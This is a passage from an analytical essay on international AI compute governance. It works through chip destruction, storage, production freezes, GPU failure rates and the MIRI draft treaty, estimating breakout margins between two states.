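Negotiators could also base the size of the cut on how accurately they can count each side's chips. Suppose they can tolerate a side having 25 percent more chips than permitted. A count that misses 5 percent of the original stock then supports a cut of up to 80 percent, because the hidden 5 percent would be a quarter of the 20 percent that the side may keep. A 90 percent cut would require a count that misses no more than 2.5 percent, and a 98 percent cut no more than 0.5 percent.

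A first cut of 50 percent could therefore go ahead with a fairly rough baseline. Inspectors would learn more while carrying it out, and the two sides could decide on the next cut afterward. But a modest first cut may not make anyone safe. At 5 million H100e, State A would still have a breakout time of 58 days and a margin of −2.

Destroying chips in stages also gives a state more time to hide some of them. *If Anyone Builds It* raises this problem for a plan to bring chips into monitored sites, starting with the largest data centers in the first 10 days and moving to smaller ones in the next 30. A destruction agreement could reduce the risk by registering every chip at the start and staging only the destruction. Checks against the register would then reveal any chip that disappeared between stages, but chips that a state never registered would remain hidden under any schedule.

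### What the destroyed chips would have earned

Another commenter objected to comparing chips with nuclear warheads, because surplus warheads have no economic use except as a source of uranium that can be diluted into reactor fuel, whereas even very old GPUs can do useful civilian work. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, draws a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was around $10 billion, whereas Nvidia's stock alone was worth $4 trillion. Sales and stock value measure different things, but the AI industry is clearly much larger.

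A 90 percent cut would remove chips that earn roughly $140 billion a year in the United States and $16 billion in China, assuming each H100e earns the $10,000 a year that CoreWeave's accounts imply. The loss of useful work would probably be smaller than those sums suggest, because customers would drop their least valuable uses first. The United States would also keep about 1.56 million H100e. China had only slightly more than that at the start of 2026, and its companies were building and running capable models with it.

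The objection is still serious, because destroying chips would also leave fewer for safety research. If inspectors could reliably check how chips are used, there would be little reason to destroy working ones. Destruction makes more sense if they can't, or if the two governments have only weeks to agree.

Governments would naturally want to destroy their least valuable chips first, which could achieve very little. Trail of Bits' *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024) reports that new GPUs come out every 18 to 24 months and each generation is about twice as powerful as the last, yet some cloud companies still have ten-year-old ones installed. Suppose a state has equal numbers of chips from four generations, with relative speeds of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Destroying the two oldest generations would remove half the chips but only 3 of the 15 units of computing power, or 20 percent.

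If the quota is set in H100e, however, retiring the oldest chips first would help inspectors. The state would have to destroy more physical chips to meet its quota, leaving fewer to track, and the remaining chips would be more likely to have security features that support monitoring.

### Sealed storage

Owners would lose less by storing chips or switching them off than by destroying them, because they could use the chips again if the agreement ended. Inspectors could check that the chips stayed off, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's tamper-evident seals offer a precedent. But a state can quickly reverse this kind of concession, as Iran did with its sealed centrifuges.

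How quickly a state can bring chips back into use depends on where they are. Suppose State A keeps 1 million H100e running and takes the other 9 million out of service. If it leaves them in their racks with the power off, it can switch them back on and finish the example's training run in 29 days, the same as if it had made no cut. If it moves them to a distant warehouse and needs 90 days to reinstall them, the run takes about 110 days, because the first million chips can start at once. If it destroys them, the run takes 289 days on the remaining million.

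Storage does make a violation easier to notice. If detection takes 30 of the usual 60 days, and a broken seal cuts those 30 days to almost nothing, State A's margin is about −1 day with the chips in their racks and +80 days with the chips in the warehouse. Destruction gives +229 days, even with the slower detection. In this example, a remote warehouse could therefore be enough, but switching the chips off in their racks would not.

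Baker suggests combining the two by requiring that chips be stored until they are unusable or obsolete, then destroyed. This would let both sides back out early on, when they trust each other least. But chips become obsolete because better ones replace them. If the agreement also stopped production of better chips, the stored ones would remain among the best in the world, and better algorithms would make them more dangerous each year.

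The two sides would also differ over whether to store or destroy the chips. If the agreement collapsed, State A would get back 9 million H100e from storage and State B only 1.8 million. Storage therefore protects State A's lead, and State B would have good reason to insist on destruction.

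## Stopping chip production and letting existing chips wear out

A state that destroys its chips can buy new ones unless production stops, so several proposals start with production. If governments halted the manufacture of AI chips and did nothing else, every stock would shrink as chips failed without being replaced. No one would have to choose working chips to scrap, and owners could keep earning money from the ones they had. The drawback of this passive build-down is that it can go only as fast as chips fail.

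### The arithmetic of attrition

If a stock loses the same fraction r of its chips every year, then:

chips after t years = starting chips × (1 − r)^t

halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r)

The table applies this to the earlier two-state example, in which State A has 10 million H100e and State B has 2 million.

| Annual loss | Stock halves in (years) | A's chips after 10 years | A's margin after 10 years (days) | B's margin after 10 years (days) | A's margin turns positive after (years) |
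|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 6.0 million | −12 | +182 | 14.2 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.5 million | +23 | +355 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 1.1 million | +210 | +1,287 | 3.3 |

Like a proportional cut, equal loss rates slow both states down but leave State A with five times as many chips as the other. If both lose 10 percent of their chips a year, the gap between their breakout times grows from 116 days to 332 days over the decade.

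If 10 percent of chips wore out each year, the breakout margin would take about 11 years to turn positive from the actual American stock of 15.6 million H100e. At Nvidia's expected output for 2026, a one-year delay would more than double the starting stock, and the same attrition would take about seven years just to bring it back to the earlier level.

Better algorithms could also cancel the effect of chips wearing out. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, State A's breakout time would drop from 29 days to 11 in the first year, even if a tenth of its chips wore out. Two-thirds of the chips would have to wear out every year to keep the breakout time at 29 days.

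### Where governments could stop production

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. The German company Zeiss makes their optics. Governments could easily check a halt in sales of these machines, but factories that already own them could keep working. A halt would also do little to China, and even a production freeze, if limited to EUV, would stop Taiwan's TSMC but not China's SMIC. Deloitte notes that the United States and the Netherlands already restrict access to EUV, and that Chinese companies are adapting older deep ultraviolet machines instead, at lower speed and higher cost.

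Closing factories would work faster. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. But TSMC also makes processors for phones and computers on its advanced lines, so governments would have to close lines that serve ordinary customers or let inspectors check what each line makes.

High-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, are more specific to AI. The supply forecast behind *AI 2027* lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the makers of this memory. If they stopped making it, Nvidia could no longer produce its current designs, but phone production could continue. Huawei is harder to stop this way because many of its newer chips probably use ordinary memory.

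A freeze would also have to cover parts that companies have already made, or Huawei could keep turning its stockpiled TSMC dies into finished chips. Negotiators would also have to decide how weak a chip must be to be exempt, because graphics chips for games could be used for AI. Fortune (2025) reports that even the processors in game consoles could contribute to AI computing over a network, though more slowly than chips in one data center.

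An idle production line is easier to verify than one operating under a quota. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, however, would let production continue under monitoring.

### How often chips fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of them, or about 246. If each of those had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost about 10 percent of its GPUs per year. SpaceDaily attributes a 9 percent failure rate to Meta's study, which probably comes from a similar calculation.

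But an interruption doesn't mean a chip has permanently failed. In that kind of training, one faulty GPU can stop the whole job, and the same GPU may work again after a restart.

Newer data from Meta imply a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. High-bandwidth memory caused 22.9 percent of them and faulty GPU computing 7.4 percent. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual, these two problems caused about 3 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. Adding faults in the devices attached to each server's internal data connections, some of which were GPUs, raises this to about 5. These figures may overstate the number of broken machines, because Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers to seven servers.

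*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best, or about 5 failures a year per 100 GPUs.

The best long-term record of GPU losses comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs, but analysts have drawn very different failure rates from it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average life of 2.8 years, or about 0.3 failures per GPU a year. At that rate, 88 percent of the GPUs would have failed within seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of Titan's failures, found that 22 percent of the 19,319 GPUs in its cleaned data had failed. If they had all run for seven years, the annual loss would have been 3.5 percent.

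The true rate was probably somewhere between these. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) counts more than 30,000 GPUs used in a machine with room for fewer than 19,000 at a time, so many ran for less than seven years. *GATE* also notes that some original units failed unexpectedly early and that replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so the first batch may have had a defect.

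Studies disagree on which part fails first. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzed two and a half years of errors from Delta, an academic AI system, and found GPU memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. In Meta's newer job, however, memory was the leading cause of trouble. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as the older A100s.

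This evidence fits permanent losses of 3 to 10 percent a year better than losses of 20 percent. At 3 to 10 percent, the stock of chips would take between 7 and 23 years to halve if chip production stopped.

The wide range of plausible loss rates would let a state hide chips by overstating its losses. Suppose State A reported losses of 10 percent a year, which inspectors would find plausible, but really lost 4 percent. After ten years it would have 3.2 million more H100e than it declared. Inspectors could prevent this by accepting a reported failure only when the owner handed over the dead chip for destruction.

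### Worn out or merely outdated

Some widely quoted lifespans are much shorter. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect who blamed heat and electrical stress. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the claim to an anonymous investor's Twitter post, which quoted what was probably a paid interview. He notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old chips at full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. He acknowledges that newer chips may be less reliable because they draw more power.

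Companies often replace chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center with a fixed power supply can earn several times as much from the same electricity by installing newer chips. An old chip loses money once its power and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. Goedecke cites an estimate that Nvidia's B100 does five times the work of an A100 with twice the power.

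A freeze would remove most of the pressure to replace old chips, because there would be no better ones to buy. Owners would keep their chips running for as long as they could, and rising rental prices would make repairs more worthwhile. Epoch AI assumes that developers won't use chips like the A100 to train frontier models again, which is reasonable while better chips keep arriving but not after production stops. Epoch AI's typical lifespan of three to six years, and the four to six that Nvidia defends, are therefore poor guides to how fast the stock of chips would shrink under a freeze.

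### What would change the ratio

If the two states lose chips at different rates, the ratio changes:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × ((1 − A's loss rate) ÷ (1 − B's loss rate))^t

The table shows several ways this could happen, along with the effects of storage and continued production. Every case starts from the same two stocks as before.

| Case after 10 years (illustrative) | A's chips | B's chips | Ratio | A's margin (days) | B's margin (days) |
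|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose 10% a year | 3.5 million | 700,000 | 5 to 1 | +23 | +355 |
| A loses 5%, B loses 15% | 6.0 million | 390,000 | 15 to 1 | −12 | +675 |
| A loses 15%, B loses 5% | 2.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.6 to 1 | +87 | +182 |
| Both lose 10%, but A stores half its chips | 6.7 million | 700,000 | 10 to 1 | −17 | +355 |
| Both lose 10%, but B makes 400,000 a year | 3.5 million | 3.3 million | 1.1 to 1 | +23 | +28 |

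Newer chips have more of their working life left, and most American chips are new because the stock has grown so quickly. But a newer design isn't always more durable, as the H100's memory errors show. How well Huawei's chips last under the same load would matter a great deal to China.

The need for **spare parts** also favors large owners. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Without repairs, those rates would have removed 22 to 46 percent of IBM's hardware in a year. During a freeze on AI chips, technicians could still replace cables, drives and other ordinary parts, but they couldn't easily replace high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Cui estimated that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. An owner of 10 million chips could set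 that aside more easily than an owner of 2 million.

**Gentler use** can make chips last much longer. Titan's GPUs sat in stacked cages, with cold air entering at the bottom. According to Goedecke, over 90 percent of the GPUs in the lowest positions still worked after six years, compared with a little over 60 percent of those higher up in the same bottom cage. Those rates imply annual losses of under 2 percent and about 8 percent. A state preparing to break out could cool its chips better, or store some of them while its rival's chips wore out serving customers. The table's storage case assumes that stored chips don't age and can restart at once, which is the worst case for the rival.

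Software can make up for some hardware failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and spend 10 of those minutes recovering, so only 44 percent of the time would go to training. Their method lets most of the machines keep training during a repair and raises that share to 80 percent. A state with such software would train 1.8 times as fast on the same failing chips.

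Uneven limits on factories could reverse the ratio. Suppose the freeze stopped TSMC but Huawei kept making 880,000 H100e a year, and both countries lost 10 percent of their chips annually. China's stock would grow from 1.8 million H100e and match the shrinking American stock after about nine years, when each country had around 6 million. Both margins would then be −12 days. For safe parity, China would have to stop production before its stock reached 4.8 million.

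### Who has proposed it

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wants governments to dismantle the compute supply chain, both the existing AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the affected companies and pay people who handed in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also monitor specialists who could secretly rebuild the industry. Krueger thinks this would avoid a choice between mass surveillance and letting dangerous AI spread, but warns that it will work less well as chips and chipmaking knowledge accumulate.

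He thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have improved only slightly in recent years. This is more convincing if factories are still allowed to make phone chips. A reader asked him whether he meant to close TSMC entirely. A full closure would be easier to verify but would affect many industries besides AI.

The AI Futures Project also discusses a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. Its main recommendation, Plan A, is to develop AI more slowly and under monitoring, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes the project's view that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race. In the versions of Plan S that the project prefers, work on making frontier AI more capable would stop for several years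 of planning and then resume.

In the online discussion that the AI Futures Project opened, a commenter suggested making a collapse less dangerous by destroying many chips, the factories and the EUV machines, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. The commenter guessed that if the race restarted, it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. The project replied that this was a variant of Plan S and might be as good as Plan A or better.

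Factories that merely stood idle would offer much less protection. If the American stock shrank by 10 percent a year, it would fall from 15.6 million H100e to 5.4 million after ten years. If the factories then resumed production at Nvidia's 2026 rate and American companies bought all the chips, the lost computing power would be replaced in about five months.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped produce the plan, prefers either Plan S or a version of Plan A that relies on restricting the supply of compute. Research on algorithms would continue, but the shortage of chips would slow it. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

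That estimate depends on how much of algorithmic progress requires more compute. At the historical rate, 15 years of progress would cut the computation required by a factor of 14 million, and no plausible attrition could offset that. Another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on compute. If a freeze stopped all of that progress, the computation required would fall by about 10 percent a year, and attrition at the same rate would keep breakout times roughly constant. This case is optimistic because researchers could still run experiments on the remaining chips.

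Plan A would let compute grow while holding back software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that total compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so AI could advance far faster if the deal broke down. In the two-state example, the first hundredfold increase would cut State A's breakout time from 29 days to seven hours. Freezing chip production would avoid that drop even if it did nothing to equalize the two states' breakout margins.

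In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger proposes a coarser limit, under which the United States and China would agree on how many more gigawatts of data centers each may build. Large data centers are visible from space, and to check compliance he would add chip accounting and inspections modeled on those for nuclear material. He argues that the companies would benefit too, because they are building faster than customers can put AI to use, but none dares to slow down alone.

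Computing could still grow under a cap on power, however, because companies could replace old chips with more efficient ones. By the figures Goedecke cites, swapping A100s for B100s would give 2.5 times as much computing from the same electricity. If both states in the example made the same gain, State B's breakout time would fall from 145 days to 58 and its margin would turn negative. Wenger's limit would protect the margins for long only if new chips were limited too.

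### Would a hidden project matter more?

The project's reply to the dismantling proposal raised the concern that, after a decade without legal compute, a secret project with 100,000 hidden GPUs might give a government a decisive advantage. The same project would give it little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more compute. In the reply's scenario, negotiations over restarting AI drag on until 2040, while the secret project makes its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient and comes within a few years of automating AI research.

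The commenter who had proposed dismantling was less worried about secret projects. Governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip machines might not want one, and the commenter thought spies had a more than 70 percent chance of finding it, in which case the other side would probably bomb it. Most of the hidden GPUs would also break after about five years and could not be replaced. A secret AI would also have fewer chips and robots to take over, because the world would have given them up. Another participant objected that each country would still gain power by cheating, however dangerous both believed AI to be.

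Breakage would slow a hidden project, but better algorithms could more than offset the delay. If the hidden GPUs were 100,000 H100s, the example's training run would take 2,894 days. If half of them failed every five years, only 25,000 would remain after ten years, and the run would take four times as long. Algorithms ten times as efficient would then shorten it to 1,157 days, and algorithms a hundred times as efficient would shorten it to 116. At the failure rates implied by Meta's newer data, 60 to 74 percent of the GPUs would survive the decade, and a government could extend their lives by leaving them switched off until its researchers were ready. Much of the reassurance therefore has to come from finding the project, as it does after any deep cut in chips.

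### The countries that make the chips

A US-China deal to stop chip production would place much of the cost on other countries. Rodriguez and Cox say that the AI Futures Project's agreement would begin with the US and China but eventually include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain. The other countries would have good reason to ask for compensation, and Krueger's proposed buyouts are one way to pay them.

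Taiwan would probably object most, because it would lose the business of making most of the world's advanced AI chips, and other countries would have one less reason to care about its security. It would accept a freeze that let TSMC keep making phone and computer chips more easily than a closure. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung could switch some of their capacity to ordinary memory, though they would lose the fast-growing AI market. Japan supplies materials and machines to chip factories, so its losses would depend on how many production lines closed.

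The Netherlands has already accepted limits on ASML's sales to China, but stopping chip production would be a much bigger loss because it would remove most customers for new EUV machines. If ASML stopped building them for years, it might lose the suppliers and staff it would need to start again. The United States could put heavy pressure on all four, since advanced chip factories depend on American technology. But governments that joined under pressure would have less reason to report violations by their own companies.

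Nobody has a good estimate of the total cost. The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry expected a huge stock market crash, but guessed it would be at most twice as bad as the one Plan A would cause. Others replied that investors would lose much more from a century-long delay than from a ten-year one.

China would have to stop making its own chips, and its government has valued that production enough to turn away Nvidia's chips. With the stocks of early 2026, a freeze would also lock in an American advantage of nearly 9 to 1. But continued production could widen the gap. If American companies bought 78 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, matching their share of the existing stock, and China added only Huawei's output, the ratio would grow to about 12 to 1 in a year. Beijing might therefore accept a freeze if it expected to fall further behind, but it would refuse if it expected its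 factories to catch up later.

China would have more reason to agree if it could keep producing chips until it had 3 million H100e, while the American stock shrank to the same level as chips wore out. That would take almost 16 years if the United States lost 10 percent of its stock a year, and more than seven years if it lost 20 percent. Few governments would wait that long for parity, so the United States would probably have to retire working chips as well.

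## The MIRI draft agreement to move chips into declared facilities

Countries would have less reason to retire working chips if they could see what each other's chips were doing. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty based on this idea, with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

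The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would be its only members at first. A technical body would organize inspections and set detailed rules, but either country could veto its decisions. According to the MIRI paper, the two countries together could bring in nearly all the others. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

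### What the draft limits

The draft sets limits on the computation that goes into training a model:

- Nobody may use more than 1e24 FLOP to train a new model.
- Nobody may use more than 1e23 FLOP to train a finished model further, even if the model is older than the agreement.
- Anyone who plans to use more than 1e22 FLOP must first report the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
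- Smaller runs need no approval.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft limits training computation instead. The highest limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025. They set it that low partly to leave room for algorithms to improve. Members would also ban research on more efficient algorithms and better AI chips.

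### From scattered clusters to declared facilities

The facility rules apply to any "covered chip cluster," a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in one place, work together over a network, or have connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be a covered cluster.

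The memory limit matters for chips like the H20, which has about 15 percent of an H100's speed but at least as much memory. A limit on speed alone would let an owner keep more than 100 H20s unmonitored, but with the memory limit, 17 would be too many.

Each government would first look for the clusters in its own country. Owners would have to report them, and officials could check the reports against the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. Officials could also interview people who build data centers and look for unusual electricity use. An aluminum smelter draws about as much power as a large data center, so inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none had been converted into a data center. Governments could offer to buy chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair.

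Each government would have 120 days to bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities. It would also give the technical body a register of the chips' types, serial numbers, locations and network connections, updated at least every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they were, under the same owners, once they had cameras and other security equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

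After that, moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

The MIRI draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters, which could train a forbidden model fastest. In estimating training times, the draft assumes that each H100e is about two and a half times as fast as in the two-state example.

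| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 1e22 FLOP | Time to reach 1e24 FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The timetable allows up to two years for the smallest covered clusters, although the treaty's text gives governments 120 days. Officials also might not reach a cluster of just under 10,000 chips until day 10, and before then it could finish a forbidden run in little more than a day. That would violate the treaty but wouldn't bring anyone close to a breakout, because the same cluster would need about 80 years to perform the example's 1e28 FLOP.

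Each country would check the other's compliance by sending inspectors to declared facilities, accompanying chip transfers and using its own intelligence agencies. If it suspected an undeclared site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. But the Executive Council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so China could block one in China and the United States could block one at home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no right to refuse, although no state has yet requested an inspection under that rule. The MIRI draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year, too few to visit the 50 or so small sites that could hold 500,000 hidden H100e.

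Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onward, following processors and high-bandwidth memory through packaging and assembly to a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap annual production, so that no state could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

Chip sales between members would normally get approval, nearly the opposite of current US policy toward China, though the treaty wouldn't require anyone to sell. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent, because a factory can add to a country's chip stock for many years.

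### Is a limit of 16 chips too low?

A commenter in an online discussion of the draft argued that the treaty could allow more than 16 H100s, since the largest training runs at the time, which used about 5e26 FLOP, hadn't caused a catastrophe. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years for one of those runs. The limit could be 64 chips if the aim was to make such a run take about 50 years, even after algorithms had become ten times as efficient.

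A member of the MIRI team replied that H100s can train about twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the time. But the main disagreement was about how large a training run to prevent. The commenter worried about runs of 5e26 FLOP, whereas the draft prohibits runs above 1e24 FLOP, 500 times less.

A cluster of 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit of 1e24 FLOP, and a cluster of 64 would take six months. Cheaters could also link small clusters. If the clusters worked together perfectly, ten clusters of 16 chips would reach the limit in 73 days, and ten clusters of 64 would reach it in 18 days.

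Scher and colleagues add that few individuals own 16 H100s, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the rule by accident. They admit the limit would be hard to enforce because small clusters are hard to find, but think it might still have to fall to 8 H100s.

How long either limit would work depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, 16 chips could match one of those 5e26 FLOP runs with a year of training after about six years, and 64 chips could do so after about five. Quadrupling the limit would therefore shorten the protection by a little over a year, but inspectors would have fewer clusters to find. I think this makes the commenter's proposal more reasonable than it first appears, but it also means that the research ban matters more than the choice between 16 and 64.

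The research ban would be hard to enforce on clusters this small. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were made with fewer than 8 H100e, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier would often need more chips, which would make them easier to find.

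### Which monitoring methods are ready

In a declared facility, inspectors must distinguish permitted work, such as running existing models for customers, from forbidden training. If they can't, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

Scher and Thiergart found that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods needed years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, similarly concluded that whistleblower programs need no new technology, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers improved them. The table combines these assessments with those in the MIRI draft.

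| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are present and whether any leave | Usable now |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Hidden sites or forbidden work | Usable now, but dependent on what people know and are willing to reveal |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology |
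| Repeating some of the declared work | Whether the operator's records are accurate | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Devices that record network traffic or power use | Whether the chips are doing undeclared work | Needs more research to resist cheating |
| A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip | What is in the chip's memory | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation |
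| Security features built into the chip | A protected record of the chip's work | Two to five years for a strong version |

Slow connections between groups of chips look like the most promising early option. With the algorithms of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. Each group could answer customers' questions, but many groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code, which would protect commercial secrets. Better methods of distributed training could overcome this limit, so the draft would restrict research on them.

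Limiting connections does not prevent dangerous uses of models that already exist. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Inspectors would then also have to check what people were asking the models to do, and it is unclear how hard that would be.

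### What consolidation does to the breakout margins

In the two-state example, consolidation leaves the breakout times at 29 days for State A and 145 for State B, so it can help only by speeding up detection and response. The table divides the usual 60 days into 30 for detection and 30 for the response. The shorter detection and response times are illustrative and don't come from the draft.

| Case | Detection (days) | Response (days) | A's margin (days) | B's margin (days) |
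|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consolidation | 30 | 30 | −31 | +85 |
| Inspectors at every facility | 2 | 30 | −3 | +113 |
| Inspectors and a prepared shutdown | 2 | 7 | +20 | +136 |
| The state openly seizes its own facilities | 0 | 30 | −1 | +115 |

Faster detection alone doesn't quite make State A's margin positive. The other side also needs a quick way to stop the training run. If it has both, the margins are positive but still 116 days apart, so consolidation can make margins sufficient without making them equal. With the actual chip stocks of early 2026, detecting and stopping a run in nine days would give the United States a margin of +10 days and China a margin of +152 days.

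Gathering the chips in fewer places also makes them easier to disable or destroy later. Suppose State A keeps its 10 million H100e in 100 facilities of equal size. If the other side disabled 90 of those facilities at the start of the run, State A would need 289 days to finish it, the same as after a 90 percent cut in its chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which only the MIRI draft includes consolidation. It treats complete shutdown as the last resort, because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Shutdown would work against a company that broke the rules, but not against a government that controlled the operator. Large, known facilities would also be easier targets for a rival that wanted to attack first, which could make governments reluctant to concentrate their chips.

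### Why the draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues doubt that the extra breakout time gained by destroying chips is clearly worth losing the use of them, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify how they are used. Keeping the chips also gives countries a reason to join, since members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders.

This argument is more convincing for secret cheating than for open withdrawal. Inspectors might notice within days if State A secretly started a forbidden run in a monitored building. Monitoring wouldn't speed up detection of an open withdrawal, because everyone would know about it immediately.

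The draft's strict exit terms are meant to prevent this. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either transfer its covered clusters and chipmaking machines to a place the Council approves or make them permanently unusable. A state that complied would have to rebuild its AI infrastructure before it could break out. But a state leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. It could expel the inspectors on the first day and start training with its full stock.

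State B would then have 29 days to stop State A. The draft allows members to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, seize chips and, as a last resort, carry out military strikes. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop rogue states, though they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Success is plausible against a small country facing the United States and China together, but much less plausible if one of those two leaves, because the other might have to attack a nuclear power within weeks.

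If nobody stopped State A, it would finish 116 days before State B. The earlier bans might slow State A down, because its researchers would have gone years without training a frontier model and might need several attempts. But it might also have used small, unmonitored clusters to prepare.

If inspectors need a few years to develop reliable ways to monitor chips, members could move the switched-off ones to distant storage, which would lengthen breakout times without reducing current use.

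MIRI mentions several ways to make withdrawal harder but doesn't include them in the draft agreement. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also place important AI facilities in third countries.

A switch that worked within a day would give State A a margin of +28 days. But each government would have to give its rival the power to shut down much of its computing, and engineers would have to design a switch that a government couldn't remove or bypass.

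### Lighter checks and the American lead

Armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want foreign inspectors in their data centers. The draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but warn that countries could find it harder to accept if they thought the differences were unfair.

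The risk depends on how many chips get the lighter checks. Suppose the other side still needs 60 days to detect and stop a violation at a sensitive site. State A could safely keep 1 million H100e in such sites, because those chips would need 289 days to finish the run. If it kept half its stock there, the chips would need only 58 days, leaving a margin of −2 days. State B could put all its chips in sensitive sites and still have a margin of +85 days. Limiting both states to the same number of H100e in these sites would therefore be safer than letting each exempt the same percentage of its stock. The cap would have to fall as algorithms improved.

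Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the draft's drawbacks. By their estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But the draft preserves the American lead in chips, which was nearly 9 to 1 at the start of 2026. American opponents could object that their country was giving up a race it was winning, and Chinese opponents that the United States would keep the chips it needed to win if the agreement collapsed. Other members would have grounds to complain about accepting inspections under rules that initially only Washington and Beijing could change.

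## The AI 2040 plan for mutually inspected data centers

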